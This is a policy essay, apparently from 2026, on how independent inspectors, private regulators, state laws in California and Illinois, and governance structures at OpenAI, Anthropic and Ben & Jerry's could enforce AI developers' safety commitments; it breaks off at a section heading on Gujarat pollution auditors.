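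A stop also costs money, and sometimes the inspector will be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a two-week stop costs a developer $200 million and prevents a release that might cause $10 billion of harm. The stop is worth ordering whenever the chance of that harm is above 2%, because 2% of $10 billion is $200 million. If the inspector orders stops when the chance is 5%, the decisions are sound on average, but 19 out of 20 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. After a few expensive false alarms, managers would have a popular argument for getting rid of the inspector.

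Fast appeals would reduce the cost of each mistake. The contract should also protect inspectors who order a stop in good faith. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a single $200 million claim could bankrupt it. An inspector who risks bankruptcy will rarely order a stop. The common fund could instead cover part of the loss from a stop that an appeal overturns.

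Inspectors are less likely to make mistakes when they have to establish a fact than when they have to estimate a danger. They can usually find out whether anyone ran a required test, but whether a model is too dangerous to release often has no clear answer. The case for letting inspectors stop work is therefore much stronger when they are enforcing specific commitments than when they can halt anything that worries them.

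The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. METR also has work at OpenAI, and many people with the right skills have worked for a developer or may want to. Making inspectors wait before joining a developer protects their independence but may discourage applicants. Six people could still check a short list of promises before each major release, though they could not vouch for everything else the company does.

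### Applying inspectors to the example promise

Suppose a developer plans to break the example promise by releasing a model with untested safeguards. An inspector with an employee's access could find out, perhaps weeks before the release, by looking for the test results or asking the testing team. OpenAI's assessors might never look, because none of their assignments covers the company's compliance with its commitments. METR's team at Anthropic could discover the missing tests and publish a warning, but Anthropic could still release the model.

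Under the proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the supervisor would tell the named senior person, who could settle the matter that afternoon by ordering the tests. If that person refused, the supervisor would go to the board and then to the independent body. With only days left, the supervisor could impose an emergency stop, since the release is on the published list. The developer could appeal by producing the test results. Otherwise the stop would last until the developer ran the tests.

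The case is harder if the safeguards have failed their tests, because the promise does not clearly require them to pass. The supervisor could refer the question to an independent board, but it would be better for the contract to state a pass mark from the start.

The developer might also ignore the order, and a supervisor who can only send orders could not block the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues want irreversible decisions to require two keys. A contract could apply this literally by making the release system require codes from both the supervisor and the company. The developer's engineers could probably find a way around it, but they would have to do so deliberately and would leave evidence for a court.

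## The case for putting law behind private enforcers

A law can bind developers that never sign a contract with an enforcer. It can also give private enforcers things they would otherwise have to bargain for, such as access to records and a penalty for withholding them. Most people who want such a law expect private experts to do some of the work, but they disagree about whether developers should be free to stay out and who should have the final say.

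### Three ways to divide the work

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wants developers to join private standards bodies voluntarily. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that a government commission license these bodies after checking their expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish safety standards and audit its members every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer over harm that someone else caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government could withdraw the licence of any body that ignored violations.

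Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards. Courts rule on one case at a time, after the harm, and developers can't easily predict what a court will require. Under his plan, developers would know the standard in advance.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that government decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper or better ways to reach the government's targets, and the government would check their results. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that an industry that regulates itself does not answer to the public.

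Others want a public regulator with its own powers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill based on private certifiers, quotes three advocacy groups that objected to privatising government authority over such an important industry. They thought the best option was to regulate AI like any other product that can do substantial harm.

Dario Amodei moved towards this view in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes his call for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high standards. He would have a "qualified third party" do the testing, so his plan could include private inspectors, provided they do not make the final decision.

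### Expertise and speed

Supporters of private bodies say that government cannot keep up with AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before anyone implements them. That is a good reason to keep the details out of statutes, but a public agency could also update its rules without waiting for the legislature. Staffing is a stronger argument for private bodies, because they can offer salaries closer to those that developers pay. They can also replace a testing method without formal rule-making.

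The government still has to know enough to choose the private bodies and notice when they do a bad job. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reported doubts that the state attorney general had the resources or technical skill to assess applicants' plans. When a later draft gave much of this work to a seven-member commission, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for health care, transport, cybersecurity and every other use of AI.

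Supervising a few private auditors should take fewer experts than auditing every developer. But the government would still need some experts, because without them it would have to judge auditors by their qualifications and reputation, and could easily license one whose tests miss the most dangerous failures.

### Competition to be lenient

A private regulator that needs clients has a reason to please them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lower their standards to win business. Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on the government to prevent this by checking results and revoking the licences of regulators that fail.

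That could work for frequent accidents. If one regulator's clients make self-driving cars that crash twice as often as everyone else's, the government will soon have enough data to show it. Catastrophes are too rare for this kind of comparison. In a hypothetical example, a strict regulator and a lenient one each oversee five developers for five years. Each of the strict regulator's clients has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each of the lenient one's clients has a 2% chance. The strict regulator has about a 78% chance of seeing no catastrophe among its clients. The lenient one still has about a 60% chance, even though each of its clients is twice as likely to cause one in any year.

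The government would therefore learn very little from a clean record and would have to examine the regulators' methods instead. It could repeat some of their tests and study near misses. It could also assign regulators to developers, which would remove most of the regulators' reason to be lenient but also most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark hope will produce better methods.

Protecting certified developers from lawsuits makes lenient certification more harmful, because the public loses the right to sue as well as a careful inspection. Ball's exceptions for recklessness and gross negligence limit the harm, but the protection he proposes covers misuse by other people, which many safety commitments are meant to prevent. Insurers would also have fewer claims to pay, and so less reason to inspect developers.

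### Holdouts and work moved abroad

A voluntary scheme is likely to attract developers that already take most of the required precautions, since they can collect the reward with few changes. Developers that want to skip those precautions have the most reason to stay out. Liability protection may tempt a rich company that fears enormous claims, but it offers less to a start-up that could never pay them. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme avoids this problem, at least within the adopting government's territory.

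Lawmakers still have to decide which companies to cover. According to Cooley (2026), a law firm, the main duties in Illinois's new AI law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. An independent start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model with that much computation, and avoid the audits because its revenue was still below the threshold.

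A developer could also move its work. A government can set conditions for selling a model in its territory, but it has much less power over a company that trains the model abroad and uses it only internally, or that publishes it for anyone to download. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that countries, like companies, cannot slow one another's work. Public regulators are no better placed than private ones to deal with this. A contract may have an advantage, because a developer can promise to admit inspectors to its sites in every country.

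The same problem arises on a smaller scale among American states. TechNet, a trade association, complained to the Assembly committee that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own schemes and that developers might face incompatible demands. A single federal law would solve this, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that federal legislation remained stalled.

### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

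Developers could try to deal with holdouts themselves by all agreeing to slow down, but such an agreement might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of many agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, with little further inquiry. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might see this as a plain agreement to limit output, because their customers would have to wait for better products.

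A safety justification might not protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would design dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful.

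Companies can also use cooperation on safety as cover for doing less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution. The companies settled without admitting to a conspiracy.

A developer that separately hires inspectors to test its models runs much less antitrust risk. The supervisors that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would be more exposed, because their power to stop large training runs would begin only when enough competitors had signed. If a statute ordered every developer to wait for a test, developers would not need to agree among themselves. Congress could also exempt a safety agreement from antitrust law. A state can shield a private body from that law only if the state clearly intends to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises the body. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection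 to North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, because the state had not supervised it. A standards body run by AI developers would probably need active state supervision to be protected.

### Four arrangements in practice

California, Illinois, and OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general all combine public and private power, but in very different proportions. An early draft of California's SB 813 is included because it was much closer to Ball's proposal than the law the governor signed.

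| Arrangement | Who chooses the private body | What it may demand | Who can punish whom | What the developer gains or risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 draft | The attorney general approves certifiers; developers choose whether to use one | Whatever the certifier's approved plan requires | Certifier can withdraw a certificate; attorney general can remove the certifier | Near-immunity from injury and property claims |
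| SB 813, as signed | A state agency approves auditors; developers choose whether to hire one | Only what the developer agrees to | Agency can suspend or remove the auditor's designation | An audit that may help in court |
| AB 1405, as signed | Auditors register with the state; developers hire them | No general right to records | Agency can remove the auditor and refer it for enforcement | More reliable audits; no new penalty |
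| Illinois SB 315 | The developer hires an independent auditor | All materials reasonably necessary | Attorney general can fine the developer | Fines and publicity for violations |
| OpenAI's 2025 terms | The OpenAI Foundation's board chooses its safety committee | Safeguards, or a halt to a release | Foundation can replace directors; attorneys general can take legal action | Permission to restructure; legal action if it breaks the terms |

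### How SB 813 lost its main incentive

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told legislators that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers under the first draft. The attorney general would have had to approve at least one organisation, but could not have changed that organisation's plan for certifying models. The certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry once a year.

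A certificate would have protected almost everyone involved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family would have had to prove intentional misconduct to sue either the company or the software's developer. That protection went well beyond Ball's proposal. The committee also pointed out that companies would have had a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about one might make the harm seem intentional.

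The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection. Under the next version, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could have offered evidence against this. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the legislature then deleted the presumption and replaced the attorney general with a new state commission. By June 2026, the bill required the commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for exceeding it.

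The commission was also dropped from the bill. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed amendments in August that removed it and the duty to write standards, but still opposed the bill. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7, but approved the final changes by 37 to 0.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". These auditors may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence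 Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the system voluntary, and the law states that no developer has to use it.

The legislature was right to remove the near-immunity, but the remaining legal benefit is small. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The Business Software Alliance fears that this will push companies to buy audits as a defence, and wanted the law to stop anyone from using the lack of an audit as proof of fault. Some of this pressure would be useful, because the law otherwise gives a reluctant developer hardly any reason to join.

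### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed at the same time, regulates auditors rather than developers. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. Another California law already requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so an audit of the example promise would probably require a registered auditor.

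*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the auditor to state in its report whether the company followed its internal safety standards, as far as the audit covers them, and to disclose any gaps in the evidence or access it received. These rules are useful because a developer that withheld its test results would find it harder to present the audit as complete. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company it audited, so the public might never learn about the gaps.

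People can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state, and the auditor may not punish employees who do so. The agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. These powers address an objection to compulsory audits from business groups, who said that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no settled procedures or rules of conduct. California has begun to establish the profession before requiring most developers to hire auditors.

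### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the third state to regulate these developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that legislators in California and New York had dropped audits from their versions. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill.

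Most of the Act takes effect in January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a person harmed by a violation cannot sue under it.

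Unlike the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose, these auditors do not need a state licence and cannot give the developer orders. A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 comes closer to a regulatory market. A federal centre would license private verifiers, and each large developer would have to hire one twice a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the verifiers would also assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate. This could make a real difference, because a developer can fully comply with a framework that promises little.

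### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later put its business into a company that the charity controlled. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities, so they could have gone to court over a reorganisation they thought misused the charity's assets. This gave them a strong bargaining position when OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation to raise money more easily.

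Delaware and California let the change go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted their terms. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and the right to appoint and replace its directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

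The Foundation's safety and security committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. None of the state laws gives a private body comparable power to halt a release. The committee's chair is barred from the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

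The weakness is who holds these powers. When the terms took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two did not, including the committee's chair. Directors who have approved a launch for the company may be reluctant to stop it for the Foundation. The attorneys general are an outside check, but they do not review each model and would probably learn of a missing test only after someone complained.

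The attorneys general got these terms because OpenAI needed their permission. Developers that were never charities don't need that permission, so the arrangement would be hard to copy without a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues would introduce a law only after developers have accepted an outside supervisor by contract, which is roughly how banking supervision developed. But a developer that objects to the contract would probably lobby against the law too.

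### Applying Illinois's audits to the example promise

Suppose a large developer includes the example promise in its published framework. In February 2028 it releases a model that has crossed the danger threshold, before anyone has tested the named safeguards. The developer has broken Illinois law, because the Act requires it to follow its own framework. But the developer does not need an auditor's approval before a release, so customers can start using the model that day.

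The auditor begins work in October and asks for the test results. The developer cannot lawfully refuse, because the results are clearly necessary for the audit. When the developer admits that none exist, the auditor describes the violation in the report, along with the developer's explanation. The attorney general can now impose a fine, eight months after the release.

The fine would hardly matter to a large company. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a compulsory audit, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for a first violation. The published summary may do more harm, especially if business customers or insurers decide they cannot trust the developer.

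If the safeguards had failed their tests, the auditor would have to decide whether the developer had "substantially complied". The developer could also have deleted the promise in January. The auditor might then have no broken promise to report, because the audit covers compliance with the framework. The verifiers in the federal draft could at least criticise the weakened framework.

The timing of the audit is a bigger problem than the size of the fines, though larger fines would make the developer take the audit more seriously. The law could require an auditor to confirm before release that the tests were run, and let the attorney general ask a court to block a release without that confirmation. Missing tests would then come to light while the developer could still run them.

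## Can the company or its investors remove the enforcer?

An enforcer that discovers missing safety tests before a release may still fail if the company can dismiss it before it acts. Some critics therefore expect that if investors can remove trustees or inspectors, those enforcers will give way whenever a decision becomes expensive. Others worry more about an enforcer that nobody can remove, because it could do great damage without answering to anyone. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. At Anthropic, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can override the trust. At OpenAI, no investor could dismiss the directors who tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023.

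### The fear that trustees will yield

Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown that its trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had said that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not how many had to agree. If a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held a big share of the stock, they might reach the threshold easily. The investors might never need to vote, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid opposing them.

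Stein-Perlman also treated the secrecy as evidence that the trust lacked power, since he could hardly imagine how publishing a percentage would hurt Anthropic unless it was embarrassing. That inference is weak. As one reader replied, Anthropic might have kept quiet because the trust was strong and investors who remembered OpenAI's crisis would not have liked that. Another reader thought "powerless" would be fair only if investors could easily overturn the trustees' decisions, for example by a simple majority. Stein-Perlman did not want the trustees to have unlimited power, since he thought others might need to step in if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately. He mainly wanted Anthropic to publish the terms.

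Trustees may also yield to people who have no say over their jobs. An unsigned 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, described employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about a social mission. According to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the note concluded that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. They list other sources of pressure that critics have identified, including business partners, founders and the constant need to raise money. All these pressures would remain if the override were abolished.

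### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Later disclosures answered several of Stein-Perlman's questions.

| Question in 2024 | Answer by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who are the trustees and directors? | Anthropic names them. |
| Has the trust elected any directors? | Yes. In April 2026 its choices became a majority of the board. |
| Could Amazon and Google override the trust? | Probably not. Business partners mainly hold shares that vote only where the law requires it. |
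| How large a supermajority does an override need? | Anthropic had not said by May 2026. A secondary source reports 85%. |
| What else does the trust agreement contain? | Unknown. Anthropic had not published it by early October 2026. |

None of these answers shows what would happen if the trustees defied the people who can override them.

### The fear that guardians will do too much

Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can put a company's mission ahead of its investors. They agree that guardians may do too little, but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can measure profits and reward managers for raising them, but nobody can measure how much a trustee has benefited humanity, so the company cannot reward trustees in the same way. It can only protect them from pressure, and then nobody can correct them when they are wrong.

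The result may be what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and achieve the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They think double trouble has already happened at the two where investors could not override the guardians, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

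### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and combined the business with progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and, to secure the deal, agreed to let others oversee the social mission.

Unilever kept control of Ben & Jerry's finance and operations and appointed its chief executive. An independent board took primary responsibility for the social mission and for the "essential integrity" of the brand. It could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed two of the board's 11 directors. The other nine elected their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The merger agreement also entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against a breach.

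For about two decades, the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, its objections in 2008 stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors sometimes considered suing but did not.

The public conflict began over Israel. Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream there under licence since the late 1980s. From about 2014, campaigners pressed the board to end sales in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

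The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and told NBC so. The promise was hard to keep while withdrawing only from the territories, because Israeli law forbids a company to discriminate between customers by location.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, although the company had also published disappointing results. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, Fortune, 2026) gives a loss of $20–26 billion over the following months, when Unilever had other troubles too. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022. Fried and Reiter count this among the consequences of the dispute, but a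 Reuters headline in their footnotes connects it to the "GSK debacle", a failed takeover bid, and to the arrival of an activist investor. The dispute clearly hurt Unilever, but nobody has separated that harm from the effects of the company's other troubles.

The directors tried to end Zinger's licence, and he sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him ownership of the business in Israel and the territories, with everything he needed to run it, including the Hebrew brand name, so he could sell the ice cream indefinitely.

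The board sued Unilever in July 2022, after the transfer had closed, and they settled that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers, for at least ten years. But Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and social media posts and had threatened to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims.

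In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the company's two appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes, while Magnum planned to appoint a new independent chair who would choose further directors.

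Fried and Reiter tell this history in far more detail than anyone else in the debate about AI, and most of their account is based on court filings. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

Their account supports the claim that guardians can do harm, but it is imperfect evidence about guardians nobody can remove, because Magnum removed them. Fried and Reiter reply that the removal may be unlawful and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. That is a fair answer about the damage to Unilever, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to design a permanent enforcer, since an owner willing to risk a lawsuit removed this one by amending the bylaws.

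The directors also failed partly because they had too little power. They could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever could give the licensee the business. Similarly, if an inspector can stop only a release to customers, an AI developer might get around the inspector by transferring the model to a business partner and letting the partner release it.

The scope of the directors' job was also in dispute. Fried and Reiter argue that the founding documents described a nonpartisan mission centred on matters such as sustainable farming, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside it. The directors thought their responsibility for the social mission covered the decision. An enforcer whose only task was to check whether a developer had tested named safeguards would have much less room to reinterpret its job.

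### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its business and chose their own successors. Investors could not remove them. OpenAI had warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" because its mission took precedence over profit, but Microsoft had still committed up to $13 billion.

Altman sat on the six-member board with Greg Brockman, its chair. On 17 November, the other four directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned. Safety seems to have been part of the reason for Altman's removal, as some directors thought he was bringing products to market too quickly and telling the board too little. He had also clashed with one of them, Helen Toner, over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's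 approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Personal relations may have mattered too.

Microsoft learned of the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman only minutes before the public did. Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to bring him back. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

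On 19 November Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to join them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, and Mira Murati, whom the board had briefly made interim chief executive. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman got his job back, and only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on.

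According to Gioino, former directors have since testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman misled them. A federal jury decided against Musk on 18 May 2026. He had accused OpenAI's leaders of breaking promises they made when they founded it, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The witnesses had an interest in defending their decision, but their testimony fits an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards.

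The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, who lost his job that day, and no investor could vote to reverse the decision. But the staff did not support the directors, and Microsoft offered those employees jobs. The directors were not protected by the investors' lack of an override. It is also unclear whether an override would have prevented the crisis, because investors could have used it only after the directors had acted, unless the threat of it had stopped them from acting. The employees' revolt looks much like the pressure from "superstakeholders" in *Amoral Drift*, and it supports the view that even guardians with strong legal protection may have to yield.

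Some of Stein-Perlman's readers argued about whether the directors were bound to lose. One pointed out that for long periods that week, traders on prediction markets put Altman's chance of returning soon below 50%. Another replied that the traders may not have known how strong Microsoft's position was. The directors could at least have prepared better, by explaining their reasons to employees and finding a successor whom the staff would accept. An enforcer planning to stop a release faces a similar task, though a specific broken promise would be much easier to explain than a general loss of trust.

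### How much two failures prove

Fried and Reiter claim that appointing guardians is risky, not that guardians always fail. Two failures out of two companies is less decisive than it sounds, because both would fail a quarter of the time if each had an even chance of failing. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its conflict became public, and OpenAI's arrangement lasted about four, which makes two crises in roughly 25 company-years. There is also no comparison group. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused either crisis, but ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives and sometimes regret it.

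The second half of "double trouble" is harder to establish at OpenAI than at Ben & Jerry's, where Zinger plainly ended up with more rights than he had before. Fried and Reiter note that Altman stayed at OpenAI while several safety-minded researchers, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to start rival companies. But Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they may have left for other reasons. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be today if the directors had never acted. Gioino quotes Fried as saying, "I'm not saying these people were bad people, or they did the wrong thing."

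Fried and Reiter also consider two companies that have had no comparable crisis, even though investors cannot easily remove the bodies that control them. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in the American chocolate maker Hershey and appoints all its directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. But both controllers want much the same thing as investors, because Hershey's trustees have a duty to raise money for a school and the foundation needs Novo Nordisk's profits to pay for medical research and charity. OpenAI's mission may require it to give up profitable projects, so Fried and Reiter think the two companies' success should not reassure OpenAI's investors.

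This distinction is sound, and it also narrows their own claim. Hershey and Novo Nordisk suggest that irremovable controllers are dangerous to investors only when they have a mission that conflicts with profit. A developer could avoid that conflict by giving its enforcer a share of the profits, but the enforcer would then have less reason to stop a lucrative release. The OpenAI Foundation is partly in this position, because it owns part of the company it supervises.

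### Whom the override now protects

Fried and Reiter consider an override the best answer to these risks. They expect investors to leave Anthropic's trustees alone when humanity really is in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government action. They expect investors to use the override, or threaten to, only when trustees behave unreasonably. In a summary of the paper, they predict that any other company that appoints guardians will copy Anthropic's override.

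Their expectation seems plausible if everyone can see the danger. But trustees may have to act on a worrying test result that experts interpret differently. A delay would certainly cost money, mostly the stockholders', while any harm from the release might fall mostly on other people. Investors could then sincerely think a justified delay is unreasonable. The trustees might agree to the release without any vote, as Stein-Perlman feared.

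Anthropic's stock market listing has also changed who can threaten the trustees. Outside investors probably cannot override the trust without the founders, because the founders hold a special share. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter had expected the founders' stakes to shrink as Anthropic sold more shares, which would have made the override easier for outside investors to use. Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, warns that the interests of the trust, the founders and other shareholders may differ.

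DT Next reported in November 2026 that Fried thinks the changes "watered down" the trust's authority because the founders have a say over one of its four board appointments. But he does not think the changes "fundamentally change the governance of the company". Even if he is right, they weaken his argument for the override. He and Reiter valued the override because it made trustees answer to investors, but trustees now have more reason to fear the founders, who also run the company.

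Glenn Davis, who heads a group representing large pension funds, told DT Next that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". Fried and Reiter say almost the same about guardians. The founders left OpenAI to pursue their own approach to safety, and they may protect the trustees from impatient investors. But if the trustees try to stop a release, they will have to oppose a chief executive who is one of the founders.

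OpenAI's investors have gained little by comparison. Holders of two-thirds of the shares that the OpenAI Foundation does not own can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any year, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. A change in the rules may be a more realistic threat. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list OpenAI at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

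### Making removal slow

Investors need a way to remove a reckless enforcer, but they don't need to use it in the week before a release. A contract to enforce the example promise could let a supermajority of stockholders remove the inspectors, provided they published their reasons and waited six months. The removal would not lift a stop already in force, but the developer could end that stop by testing the safeguards.

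Under these terms, investors could not remove the inspectors to get an untested model released, and a reckless team of inspectors would be gone within six months. The waiting period could still be expensive if the inspectors invented new objections, so the developer would also need a fast appeal. Delay works less well for a trust, because trustees can replace directors for almost any reason, and in six months a new board majority could do a great deal that investors could not undo.

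### What would settle the dispute

Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, call it "a kind of modest experiment". Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy the structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. But a long period without conflict would be weak evidence that it works. Ben & Jerry's had two decades without open conflict. If Anthropic's trustees never oppose its managers, the managers may be behaving well because the trustees are watching, or the trustees may have learned not to object.

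A costly conflict would be much more informative. Suppose the trustees object to a release worth billions of dollars that the founders want, and the board delays it until someone has tested the safeguards. If the trustees still had their powers a year later and the managers had kept to the delay, there would be much less reason to fear that a removable enforcer must yield. If the founders and other stockholders removed the trustees for making a reasonable objection, Stein-Perlman's suspicion would be right. If the trustees blocked a safe model and drove its developers to a less careful rival, Fried and Reiter would have a third example.

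Outsiders can learn from the conflict only if they hear about it. In 2024 Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to explain how the trust's powers could change and to commit to announcing any changes publicly. Announcing changes before they took effect would be better still, because employees, customers and regulators could object while the trustees were still in office.

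## Can an inspector be independent of the company that pays?

A developer that cannot remove its inspectors may still influence them through their fees. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different way of choosing and paying factories' pollution auditors.

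### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

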